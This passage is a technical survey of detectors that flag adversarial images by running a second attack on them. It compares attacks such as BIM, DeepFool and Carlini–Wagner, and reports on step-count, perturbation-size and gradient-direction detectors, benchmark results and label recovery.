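A run that cycles will never cross the boundary, but the boundary may still be inside the box. When Doldo and colleagues restarted from a random point after each cycle, the share of CIFAR images that withstood the attack fell by up to 0.34 percentage points. They also compared their results with those of a larger, slower collection of attacks. The two differed by at most 1 point on all but one of the ImageNet networks, at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 7 on CIFAR-100. Such differences come mostly from images where the single run missed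 a crossing inside the box.

### Attacks that search for the nearest crossing

BIM stops at its first crossing and doesn't look for a closer one. Several other attacks do:

| Attack | Norm it minimises | What it needs from the classifier | Usual cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | None | Gradient of the loss | One gradient per step |
| DeepFool | L2, with an L∞ version | Gradient of each class's logit | A few iterations, with a gradient for each class |
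| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | L2 in its most common form | Gradients of the logits | Up to thousands of gradients |
| Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) | L2 | Gradient of the loss | Hundreds of gradients |
| Fast adaptive boundary (FAB) | L1, L2 or L∞ | Gradient of each class's logit | Tens to hundreds of iterations, with a gradient for each class |
| HopSkipJump | L2 or L∞ | The predicted label only | Thousands of queries or more |

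BIM can give a closer estimate if the detector runs it repeatedly in smaller boxes. In the earlier curved example, BIM crossed the boundary at the seventh step with a reading of 0.14, compared with a true distance of 0.092. With a box radius of 0.10, the first pixel stops at 0.10 while the second continues to rise, and the run crosses at the tenth step. With a radius of 0.09, it never crosses. The 0.10 radius brings the reading much closer to the true distance but raises the step count from seven to ten, so step counts from boxes of different sizes are not comparable.

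On the same example, DeepFool overestimates the distance because it treats the boundary as flat. Its L∞ version first moves each pixel by 0.087. The boundary's curvature leaves a margin of 0.15, so DeepFool moves each pixel by another 0.150, and the first pixel ends up 0.237 from where it started. A binary search along the line between this point and the original input finds a crossing at 0.112. Binary search needs no gradients and can improve the result of any attack.

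Real boundaries are often less curved than this one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations and made changes about a fifth the size of FGSM's. On a small MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with 20 for FGSM and more than four seconds for an older optimisation method. They warned that DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. They also showed that a poor estimator can distort comparisons between networks. After they trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, FGSM overestimated the gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

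The CW attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced, turns the search into a single minimisation:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

For a detector, f is the amount by which the original class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, or zero once it no longer does (at κ = 0). The constant c sets the penalty for not crossing the boundary. If c is too small, the best solution stays on the original side. If c is larger than necessary, the optimisation puts less weight on keeping the change small. Nicolae and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest c whose solution crosses, and their library uses a binary search to look for it.

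Each value of c requires a separate optimisation. In one set of experiments, *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used 10 search steps of 500 iterations each, or up to 5,000 gradients per image. More iterations did not make the changes smaller. Fixing c saves most of this time, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), but gives up the search that keeps the change small. Even the full attack can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small move makes the total worse although a better solution exists elsewhere.

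DDN doesn't use c. After each gradient step, it rescales the whole change to the input to a chosen L2 length. It shortens this length by a few per cent if the last point crossed the boundary and increases it if not. Like DeepFool, FAB approximates the boundary as flat, but it also pulls each new point back towards the original input and keeps the pixels within their valid range.

HopSkipJump starts from an input that the model already assigns to another class and repeatedly halves the segment between it and the original input to find the boundary. It then queries random points nearby, uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, moves in that direction, and repeats. A detector's owner normally has access to the model's gradients, so a label-only attack is mainly useful for checking whether those gradients are misleading.

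### Comparison with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi published their exact and approximate results as a benchmark called UG100. They used three small architectures for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained each architecture in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with pruning. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. After normal training, they classified 90–96% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 48–56% of CIFAR-10 photographs. All the distances are in the L∞ norm.

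The solver had up to two hours for each image in its main run, and the whole project took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour per pairing of an image and a network. The upper and lower bounds still did not meet for 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. Marro and Lombardi left these cases out. If inputs that are hard to verify are also hard to attack, leaving them out makes the attacks look more accurate than they are. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. With normal training, the solver finished 95% of cases for the largest MNIST network and 75% for one with 2,674 parameters.

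The table shows how much each attack overestimated the distance when run with the faster of the two main groups of settings, averaged over the nine networks for each data set. R² measures how well a straight line relates the attack's distances to the exact ones, where 1 is a perfect fit. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an input in another class and follows the boundary towards the original input.

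| Attack | MNIST, excess | MNIST, R² | CIFAR-10, excess | CIFAR-10, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 11.7% | 0.965 | 19.2% | 0.954 |
| PGD | 16.2% | 0.905 | 20.2% | 0.947 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| CW | 22.6% | 0.904 | 17.4% | 0.923 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.7% | 0.812 | 50.6% | 0.615 |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Smallest result of all | 4.7% | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.998 |

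BIM was the most accurate single attack on MNIST and DeepFool on CIFAR-10, possibly because the boundary is closer to the CIFAR-10 images and DeepFool's flat approximation becomes less inaccurate over a shorter distance. The last row also includes random noise as a seventh method. Dropping both the noise and FGSM made almost no difference.

BIM's figures took much more computation than a single counter-attack. For each image, Marro and Lombardi tried up to 30 shrinking boxes and then 20 steps of binary search, with 200 iterations in each box. A detector that runs BIM once in a wide box will probably have larger errors. UG100 does not measure the accuracy of step counts, and it has no figures for DDN, FAB or HopSkipJump.

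The slower settings barely improved BIM on MNIST, where the excess fell to 10.9%. On CIFAR-10 the excess was 20.0%, and BIM failed to cross the decision boundary for 8% of the images. The likely cause is its step size of 0.00001, because at that size a pixel can move at most 0.05 over 5,000 iterations.

A constant percentage error would not harm a detector. Marro and Lombardi point out that a method that always overestimated by 10% would be as useful as an exact one for many purposes, because a simple correction would remove the error. The AUROC would be the same even without the correction, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. The error matters when it varies between inputs, and the high R² values for BIM suggest that it varied little on these networks. BIM's average error is also small compared with the more than tenfold difference between benign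 and adversarial inputs in Zhao and colleagues' CLEVER estimates on CIFAR-10. But all the images in UG100 were benign, so the benchmark does not show whether the error is similar for adversarial inputs, whose distances can be much smaller.

Comparisons between networks are less reliable. Even the smallest distance found by any of the attacks exceeded the exact distance by 1.7% on one MNIST network and 9.5% on another, so a difference of a few per cent in average distance could be due to the attacks rather than the networks.

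Exact distances can also be used to convert the distance an attack measures into a statistical lower estimate of the true distance. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that should exceed the true distance for only 1% of inputs. On held-out images, it did so for between 0.9% and 1.3% of inputs in 35 of 36 tests, and for 4.1% in the other. The method needs exact distances to calibrate it for each network, so it can't be used on the large networks where a lower bound would be most useful.

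### Using attacks to measure the boundary's size

Attacks can also estimate how much decision boundary there is in a region. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* does this by drawing 100,000 random points and applying FGSM to each with an ε between 0.0003 and 0.003. The share of points that change class estimates the volume of a thin band around the boundary. For a small enough ε, this volume is proportional to the boundary's surface area. FGSM fails to move some points across the boundary even though they are within ε of it, so apart from sampling error, the estimate is in principle too low.

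Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. In convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the band near the training images tended to be smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The pattern was less regular in fully connected networks. These comparisons assume that FGSM misses a similar share of crossings in each network. If gradients vanish more often in one network, it will seem to have less boundary than it does.

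The work measures distances in the L∞ norm, but its volume formula uses L2, so it relies on a nearly constant ratio between the two. For a flat boundary, the formulas given earlier make the ratio of L2 to L∞ distance ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the boundary has a random orientation in n dimensions, this ratio is almost always close to √(2n/π), or about 44 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The paper's theorem gives √(2/π), about 0.8, which must be missing a factor of √n because an L2 distance can't be smaller than the L∞ distance. The missing factor does not affect comparisons between networks that use the same images. However, a network that relies heavily on a few pixels would have a lower ratio, so its L∞ distances would overstate its L2 distances relative to those of other networks.

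## Perturbation size as a feature

A detector can score an input by how much a counter-attack changes it, treating a small change as suspicious. Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, attacked adversarial images a second time and called the results adv⁻¹, or "adversarials of adversarials". They studied the change from each adversarial image to its adv⁻¹, partly to identify adversarial images.

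### Changes in pixels and changes in probabilities

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues trace the idea to Worzyk and Kramer and describe the undercover attack, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, as a reinvention of it. Worzyk and Kramer's detectors measure the norm of the counter-attack's change to the input, while the undercover attack measures how far the counter-attack moves the softmax probabilities. According to Rottmann and colleagues, the undercover attack and one of Worzyk and Kramer's 2018 detectors also pass several measurements, such as the size of the perturbation in different norms, to an additional classifier. The undercover attack may therefore use both kinds of measurement.

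The change in probabilities during a counter-attack can add no information beyond the starting probabilities. Suppose a network has two classes and the counter-attack stops at the boundary, where each class has a probability of 50%. An input that starts at 99% changes by 49 percentage points and one that starts at 60% changes by 10, regardless of how far each is from the boundary in pixel space. The detector could calculate both changes from the starting probabilities without running the attack. The change adds information only if the counter-attack continues past the boundary or the network has more than two classes.

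AttackDist, a later detector, records the norm of the change to the input. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) write in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that it assumes the primary attack's perturbation is close to the smallest one that works, and that the smallest one moves the input to a point near the decision boundary.

The same idea works outside images. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer (2020), in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, applied it to voice commands and identified adversarial inputs with 99.9% accuracy in certain cases.

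### A proof for attacks that minimise distance

These early detectors were supported only by experiments. Rottmann and colleagues supplied a proof for the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) with κ = 0, which minimises the squared size of the change plus c times a penalty for not crossing the boundary.

The proof first shows that the attack converges to a stationary point, where the effects of the distance term and the penalty balance. This requires the classifier to be a ReLU network, which divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and is linear within each. The attack's steps must also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that together they could still cover any distance, as with a step size proportional to 1/k at iteration k. The proof also requires a large enough c, linearly independent gradients in the polytopes that meet at the stationary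 point, and a final image with no pixel at its minimum or maximum value. The last condition would often fail on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

If the attack succeeds, this stationary point has to be on the decision boundary. A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixel's change x starts at 0, the boundary is at x = 0.09, and the penalty is 0.09 − x before the boundary and zero after it. The attack then minimises

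x² + c(0.09 − x) before the boundary, and x² after it

Beyond the boundary, only the distance term remains, so every step leads back towards the start. Before the boundary, the slope is 2x − c. With c = 1, it is negative all the way to the boundary, so every step leads forward and the attack stops there, at x = 0.09. With c = 0.1, the slope reaches zero at x = 0.05, so the attack stops before the boundary and fails. A stationary point can therefore lie on the boundary or on the original side of it, but never inside the wrong class. A stationary point on the boundary need not be the boundary point nearest to the original image, but the detector doesn't require that.

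Suppose the primary attack stops at a point xₖ within a small distance r of this limit, x*. The counter-attack starts from xₖ and minimises its own sum of squared distance and penalty, treating the wrong class as the original one. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the counter-attack stays within 3r of x*.

If the counter-attack drifts to between 2r and 3r from x*, the distance term pulls it back towards xₖ. Because xₖ is within r of x*, this direction is at most 30 degrees off the direction to x*. The penalty is zero at x*, positive at the current point and linear in between, so reducing it also brings the counter-attack closer to x*. Any short enough step from this shell therefore ends nearer to x*, and a step shorter than r cannot jump across the shell. The counter-attack stays inside the ball until it crosses the boundary and stops.

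This step also requires the ball to fit inside the polytopes that meet at x*, so the primary attack must first get close enough. The penalty must have a nonzero gradient inside those polytopes, and the decision boundary must not run along an edge between them. Rottmann and colleagues expect these two conditions on the network to hold almost always after ordinary training. Finally, the counter-attack needs small steps and a large enough penalty weight.

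With the constants in the proof, the counter-attack's change is at most eight times the distance between xₖ and x*. Both shrink to zero as the number of primary iterations grows. But a benign image almost never lies exactly on the boundary, so its distance from the boundary stays above zero. In any pair of one adversarial and one benign image, the adversarial one therefore eventually has the smaller score, and the AUROC tends to 1.

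The theorem does not give the number of iterations needed for this. If a benign image is 0.002 from the boundary, the bound guarantees the right order only once the primary attack is within 0.00025 of its limit. Benign images that close to the boundary are the last the detector can tell apart from adversarial examples.

The proof does not cover BIM, because BIM has no distance term to pull the example back after it crosses the boundary. In the earlier linear example, with weights 3, −1 and 2, the original input is 0.09 from the boundary. If BIM uses its full budget with ε = 0.2, it moves every pixel by 0.2 and changes the score from 0.54 to −0.66. The adversarial example is then 0.11 from the boundary, farther than the original input was. More iterations bring a CW example closer to the boundary but can move a BIM example farther away. A version of BIM that stops when the class first changes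 ends near the boundary, usually within one step of it, but does not converge to it.

The proof also does not cover CW with a confidence parameter above zero, which is designed to continue past the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues left that case to future work, though they expected some trace of the attack's efficiency to remain. They also did not claim that the detector was impossible to evade.

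### From two dimensions to photographs

Rottmann and colleagues first tested the "two moons" problem, which is small enough to check the assumptions directly. Its points lie in a plane and form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with eight hidden units classified 93.33% of 300 test points correctly. They ran the primary attack and then the counter-attack on half of the points, and only the counter-attack on the other half, so the two sets of scores came from different original points.

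The AUROC reached 1 within 2,048 primary iterations. Whenever the primary attack ended within r of its limit, the counter-attack crossed the boundary within 3r, even at points where the ball did not fit inside the required polytopes. The primary attack was still approaching its limit after 2,048 iterations, so good detection evidently doesn't require full convergence. On CIFAR-10, where checking the assumptions isn't feasible, the AUROC also rose with the number of primary iterations.

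The larger tests used the attack's default settings, with 1,000 iterations for each attack, and three norms. The L0 "norm" counts how many numbers in the image change, however large the changes are. For each norm, there were 500 benign and 500 adversarial images from ImageNet, classified by a pre-trained Inception network. On CIFAR-10 there were 5,000 of each, except in the L∞ tests, which used 1,000. The table gives the AUROC for every pair of norms:

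| Counter-attack | CIFAR-10, L0 primary | CIFAR-10, L2 primary | CIFAR-10, L∞ primary | ImageNet, L0 primary | ImageNet, L2 primary | ImageNet, L∞ primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.919 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| L2 | 0.913 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| L∞ | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.956 |

The lowest value is 89.23% and the highest 99.73%, so the detector can be used without knowing which norm the attacker chose. This is unsurprising for L2 and L∞, because the L2 size of a change is between 1 and √n times its L∞ size, so an image very close to the boundary in one norm is also close in the other. L0 has no such relation to either norm.

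It is less clear which norm the detector should use. As labelled, the table shows the L0 counter-attack performing best in all six columns. The paper's discussion instead reads the columns as giving the detector's norm and favours L2, which also took the least computation.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With L2 for both attacks on CIFAR-10, the most accurate threshold flagged 191 of 5,000 benign images and missed 197 of 5,000 adversarial ones. With L∞, where the AUROC was 0.963, it missed only 18 of 1,000 adversarial images but flagged 160 of 1,000 benign ones. If 10 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, as in the earlier example, even the L2 detector would raise about 380 false alarms. These error rates are probably optimistic. The counts cover all the images, which suggests that the researchers chose the threshold on the same images they used to evaluate it.

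The result for CW is unusual among detection methods, since attackers value CW for its small, hard-to-see changes. The closer CW gets to the smallest possible change, the more clearly its output stands out under a second attack. Rottmann and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues had observed the same thing in experiments with the undercover attack. That method distinguished CW examples from benign images on CIFAR-10 with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for Rottmann and colleagues' L2 detector. Less efficient attacks make larger changes, which other kinds of detector may detect.

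### Why the second attack often restores the first class

A counter-attack on an adversarial example changes the predicted class, and the new class is often the correct one. Rottmann and colleagues call the proportion of such cases the return rate. When both attacks used L2, the return rate was 99.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.20% on ImageNet. They also cite a return rate of 99.6% from Worzyk and Kramer's tests on MNIST.

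With two classes, any successful counter-attack must return to the original class. With more classes, an untargeted primary attack usually ends on the boundary between the original class and the wrong one. If no third class extends into the small ball around x*, the counter-attack can only cross back to the original class. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar breeds or objects, so a third class is more likely to be nearby.

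A targeted primary attack weakens this argument. It moves the image into a chosen class, and the point where the image enters that class may border a third class instead of the original one. When Rottmann and colleagues made the primary attack targeted, the return rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.94% to 73.32%, but detection became slightly easier because the adversarial image was still close to a boundary. A detector can therefore correctly flag an altered image even when its counter-attack doesn't return the image to its original class.

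### Recovering the right label

Morimoto and colleagues used the return to the original class to correct labels. They give the example of an autonomous car that encounters an altered stop sign. Rejecting the image is not enough, because the car must still determine whether to stop. Their method takes an image that a detector has flagged, attacks it until the predicted class changes, and accepts the new class as the corrected label. It needs no training and no knowledge of the attack that produced the image.

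They tried three attacks for this second stage: BIM, DeepFool and a version of FGSM that computes the gradient once and then moves along it in up to 1,000 small steps. For each combination of three image datasets and seven untargeted primary attacks, they used 1,000 adversarial examples made from images the network had classified correctly. They recovered the correct label for between 91.1% and 100% of the examples in every case.

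The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with BIM as the second attack. The sizes are average L2 norms. The last column is the cosine similarity between the second perturbation and the reverse of the first. It is 1 if the second attack moves straight back along the first attack's direction and 0 if it moves at a right angle to that direction. JSMA and LocalSearch change a few pixels by large amounts.

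| Primary attack | Size of first change | Size of second change | Labels recovered | Similarity to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 99.2% | 0.451 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 100% | 0.833 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 100% | 0.479 |
| CW | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.568 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0064 | 99.3% | 0.045 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 91.1% | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.208 |

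The second change is about 40 times smaller than the first for DeepFool and over a hundred times smaller for the other six attacks. A detector based on perturbation size relies on this difference. The small second changes also mean that all seven primary attacks, even the one-step FGSM, ended very close to the boundary, so the experiment doesn't measure recovery on BIM examples run to their full budget. One BIM step at the stated setting of 0.05 per pixel would have an L2 size of 2.8, much larger than the second changes, so the attack library presumably searched for shorter steps as well.

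The similarity column shows that the second attack can restore the right class without reversing the first. It did so for 91.1% of LocalSearch examples, although the two attacks changed the images in almost perpendicular directions. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such an image can lie where the wrong class's region protrudes into the original class's region, so many directions lead back to the original class.

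An experiment with random noise supports this picture for some attacks. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each adversarial image and took the majority label. If the boundary near the image were flat, only about half of the copies would land on the original label's side. But with noise of L2 size 1, the vote recovered the original label for 99.0% of BIM examples on MNIST and 98.8% on ImageNet, though only 79.7% on CIFAR-10. For LocalSearch examples, even the best noise size recovered only 17–42% of labels, depending on the dataset. The gradient-based method worked better and needed almost no tuning. It also recovered more labels than an earlier method by Kao and colleagues, which removes the image regions most responsible for a prediction, although the two methods were tested on different images.

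Targeted attacks caused many more failures. The next table shows the proportion of labels recovered on ImageNet, again with BIM as the second attack, when the attacker aimed at the class that the network had ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the original image:

| Primary attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.5% | 38.8% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
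| CW | 97.7% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 82.0% | 69.2% | 63.7% | 56.8% |

Recovery falls as the target's rank falls, as the ball argument predicts, because the target class is less likely to border the original. Plots of failed cases on CIFAR-10 showed two causes. In one case, a third class lay between the wrong class and the original. In another, the two classes were neighbours, but the gradient led elsewhere. Targeted FGSM is the most damaging because it moves the input in a straight line and ends far from the original. Its average L2 change on ImageNet was 23.6 for the fifth-ranked class, compared with 0.334 for BIM.

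The method also depends on the detector that selects its inputs. Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with Zhao and colleagues' detector, which uses iteration counts. When they used BIM for both detection and correction on CIFAR-10, the detector caught an average of 94.0% of adversarial examples from four attacks, and the combined system labeled 88.8% correctly. For FGSM examples alone, the figures were 81.2% and 63.1%.

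A false alarm does more harm here than in a system that only rejects inputs. If the network classifies a benign image correctly and the detector flags it, the second attack changes the correct label to a wrong one, because it doesn't stop until the label changes. The detector accepted 86.6% of benign images in the CIFAR-10 test, and the combined system's accuracy on benign images was also 86.6%. In the road-sign example, false alarms could therefore make a car misread signs that nobody had altered.

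Morimoto and colleagues also tested a network that recognises ten spoken commands. The method recovered at least 97.9% of labels for each of five attacks. They did not test an attacker who knew about the correction and tried to steer it to another class.

### The direction of the gradient

Instead of measuring how far an image has to move, a detector can examine which way an attack would move it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, take a single FGSM step and record how it changes the network's internal output:

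Δ(x, k) = h(x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x, k))) − h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers at a chosen layer of the network, and J(x, k) is the loss for class k. The step size α is 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level, and the step does not have to cross the boundary. The detector uses only the direction of Δ. It computes that direction for three images:

- the input;
- a copy of the input with random changes to at most three pixels;
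- the most similar benign image that the network assigns to the same class, from a stored collection.

It then calculates the angular similarity for each pair. A benign image should keep nearly the same direction after a small random change, and a benign neighbour should have a similar direction. An adversarial example came from another class, so its direction should be less stable and should differ from that of its new neighbours. Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation for the four most probable classes and at two layers of the network, then give all the similarities to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

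The table shows the AUROC for two of the five primary attacks they tested. "Same attack" means they trained the random forest on examples from the attack in that column. "FGSM only" means they trained it only on FGSM examples.

| Network and images | CW, same attack | CW, FGSM only | PGD, same attack | PGD, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
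| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On all four networks, CW is harder to detect than PGD. Under the theory of perturbation size, CW should be easier to detect, because it minimises distance and PGD does not. Gradient direction may therefore complement perturbation length, particularly for attacks that continue past the boundary, although Wu and colleagues did not combine the two features.

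Other detectors use gradients without measuring a distance. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) identifies a characteristic pattern in the network's gradient behaviour after PGD and similar attacks, and can infer some details of the attack from it. The method needs only a few samples and no additional deep network, but it is specific to that family of attacks. *AdvCheck* (2023) trains a detector on gradients at a chosen layer, computed from benign images and noisy copies that the network misclassifies. It uses random noise on the assumption that this represents a wider range of attacks than examples from any one attack would.

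The gradient's direction gives much less protection against an attacker who takes it into account. Wu and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, optimizing both to cause a misclassification and to raise all the similarity scores. The AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.65, depending on the attack's learning rate. The extra objective also made the attack harder. It fooled the classifier in 54–60% of cases, compared with 78–79% when the attacker had to evade a simpler detector that measured how much random noise changed the network's output.

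## Step counts as a feature

A detector can also use only the number of steps the counter-attack takes, ignoring how far and in which direction it moves the input. Zhao and colleagues took this approach in *Attack as Defense*, which they presented at a software-testing conference in July 2021. They first checked that adversarial examples lie closer to the decision boundary than benign inputs do. They then looked for counter-attacks whose step counts rise with that distance and built detectors from those counts.

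### Distance estimates for four primary attacks

The distance check used CLEVER, which estimates a minimum distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by its steepest nearby slope. Suppose a photograph has a margin of 1.5 logits, and the margin falls by at most 30 logits per unit of distance anywhere nearby. The boundary is then at least 1.5/30 = 0.05 away. Computing the steepest slope of a large network exactly is too hard, so CLEVER takes gradients at many random points around the input and records the largest in each batch. It then estimates the true maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the sampling misses a steep region, the distance estimate is too high.

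Zhao and colleagues scored the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with adversarial examples that they made from them by four attacks. The networks came from Feinman and colleagues' earlier work. One of the attacks, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes the pixel that does most to raise the target class at each iteration. The table gives the average untargeted scores, and the ratio of the benign average to each adversarial one:

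| Images | MNIST score | MNIST ratio | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3.557 | – | 0.385 | – |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 33 | 0.274 | 1.4 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 139 | 0.033 | 12 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 65 | 0.013 | 30 |
| CW | 0.0004 | 8,893 | 0.0005 | 770 |

CW minimises the distance from the original image, and its examples are by far the closest to the boundary. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget regardless of where the boundary is, so its examples can land well inside the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the 90% confidence intervals for benign images (0.385 ± 0.185) and FGSM examples (0.274 ± 0.163) overlap. On MNIST, even the FGSM examples are much closer to the boundary than the benign digits, largely because the benign digits are so far from it.

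In *Attack as Detection* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on a newly trained MNIST network with the same architecture. Benign digits again had the highest average and CW examples the lowest, but the gaps were much narrower. The averages were 0.0069 for benign digits, 0.0031 for FGSM, 0.0022 for BIM, 0.0003 for JSMA and 0.0001 for CW. Benign digits were about three times as far from the boundary as BIM examples, down from 139 times in the earlier measurement. The attack settings had changed along with the network, so the cause of the narrower gaps is unclear. The size of the gap on one network seems to be a poor guide to its size on another.

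CLEVER is too slow for screening, because an untargeted score for one CIFAR-10 image takes 1,150 seconds. Scoring 100 benign and 400 adversarial images would take more than six days on one graphics card. A score for a single target class took 128 seconds, about a ninth as long, so the untargeted score apparently requires a separate estimate for each of the nine other classes.

### Choosing the counter-attacks

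Zhao and colleagues expected an attack to take longer on an input that is farther from the boundary. They tested this by running JSMA on 100 images from each data set and plotting the attack time against the CLEVER score. Images with higher scores took longer to attack. But all the plotted scores were between 0 and 0.3, and benign MNIST digits averaged 3.56. The MNIST plot therefore covers only inputs unusually close to the boundary, and doesn't show whether the relation holds for typical benign digits.

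They then tried eight attacks from Foolbox, an open-source attack library, on benign and adversarial MNIST digits:

- FGSM failed to separate the groups, as expected of a one-step attack.
- BIM, its L2 version, JSMA and a decision-based attack (DBA) all took clearly longer on benign digits. Zhao and colleagues kept these four.
- L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack, also separated the groups but was slower.
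- CW gave unstable differences because its binary search can stop early when it stalls, so its running time depends on the search as well as on the distance.
- A local search attack often failed to change the class, which produced many outlying times.

DBA needs only the predicted label. It starts from an input in another class and moves towards the original while staying on the far side of the boundary. Zhao and colleagues stopped it when the mean squared difference between the two images fell below 0.02. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is an L2 distance of about 7.8. By comparison, CW needed an average change of only 0.41 to push benign CIFAR-10 images across the boundary. DBA's count therefore measures how quickly the search comes within a fairly wide radius of the original, so it reflects boundary distance less directly than BIM's count does.

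The 2024 work adds significance tests for these differences. A t-test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between two averages if the true averages were equal. For running time, this probability was 0.82 with a one-step attack and about 2 × 10⁻³¹ with BIM. For BIM's step count, it was about 4 × 10⁻³⁵. The tiny values show that the averages differ, but not that a detector can tell individual inputs apart. For example, with 1,000 normally distributed values in each group, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the averages gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, but an AUROC of only 0.58.

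Both measures separated the groups, so Zhao and colleagues used the steadier one, the step count. They also considered the highest logit but rejected it because defensive distillation can multiply the logits by a hundred without moving the boundary. However, this scaling can also disrupt BIM's step count by making the gradient vanish.

The library's default cap of 10 iterations hid much of the difference in step counts between the groups, so Zhao and colleagues raised it to 500 for both versions of BIM.

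Zhao and colleagues' published code uses Foolbox 1.8.0. The documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, for a later version of Foolbox, lists a binary-search option for BIM that automatically adjusts the box radius and step size. If the step size changes between runs, equal step counts can represent different distances. Even with a fixed step size, a high count may not measure distance. Benign MNIST digits needed 148 steps on average, and a pixel can move 148 steps in one direction only if each step is less than 1/148 of its range. With larger steps, some of the steps counted must have moved pixels back or left them at a limit.

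### Comparing an input with known examples

One of the two decision rules uses nearest neighbours. The detector's owner runs the counter-attack on 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial inputs and stores the step counts. For each new input, the detector finds the K stored counts closest to the input's own and flags the input if more than half of them belong to adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues used K = 100, so the detector flags an input when at least 51 of its neighbours are adversarial.

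To use several counter-attacks, the detector stores a list of step counts for each input, such as (14, 29, 6, 252) for BIM, its L2 version, JSMA and DBA, and looks for the nearest lists. This can help when the counter-attacks give conflicting results, because an input may be close to the boundary in the L∞ norm but need changes to many pixels to cross it. But the published rule doesn't rescale the counts. On MNIST, the average counts for benign and adversarial inputs differ by 314 for the L2 version of BIM and by 132 for ordinary BIM. With straight-line distance between lists, the L2 version would therefore have much more influence on which neighbours are nearest.

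The nearest-neighbour tests were also easier than real use. Zhao and colleagues built a separate single-counter-attack detector for each primary attack, using examples from that attack. For their ensemble, they used a mixture of examples from all the attacks in the test. A real owner doesn't know which attack to expect, and Zhao and colleagues assume this themselves when they describe the problem.

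### Comparing an input with benign inputs only

The other rule needs no adversarial examples. It is the threshold from the first section, set at 1.28 standard deviations below the mean benign count. Zhao and colleagues express it as a Z-score:

z = (count − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign counts. The detector flags an input if z is below −1.28, a setting meant to give 10% false positives.

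With several counter-attacks, each one votes separately, and the ensemble flags the input if at least k of them flag it. Zhao and colleagues used four counter-attacks and k = 2. The following example works through one input. All its numbers are invented:

| Counter-attack | Benign mean | Standard deviation | Input's count | z | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 150 | 60 | 66 | −1.40 | Adversarial |
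| BIM, L2 version | 350 | 120 | 170 | −1.50 | Adversarial |
| JSMA | 240 | 100 | 130 | −1.10 | Benign |
| DBA | 320 | 110 | 210 | −1.00 | Benign |

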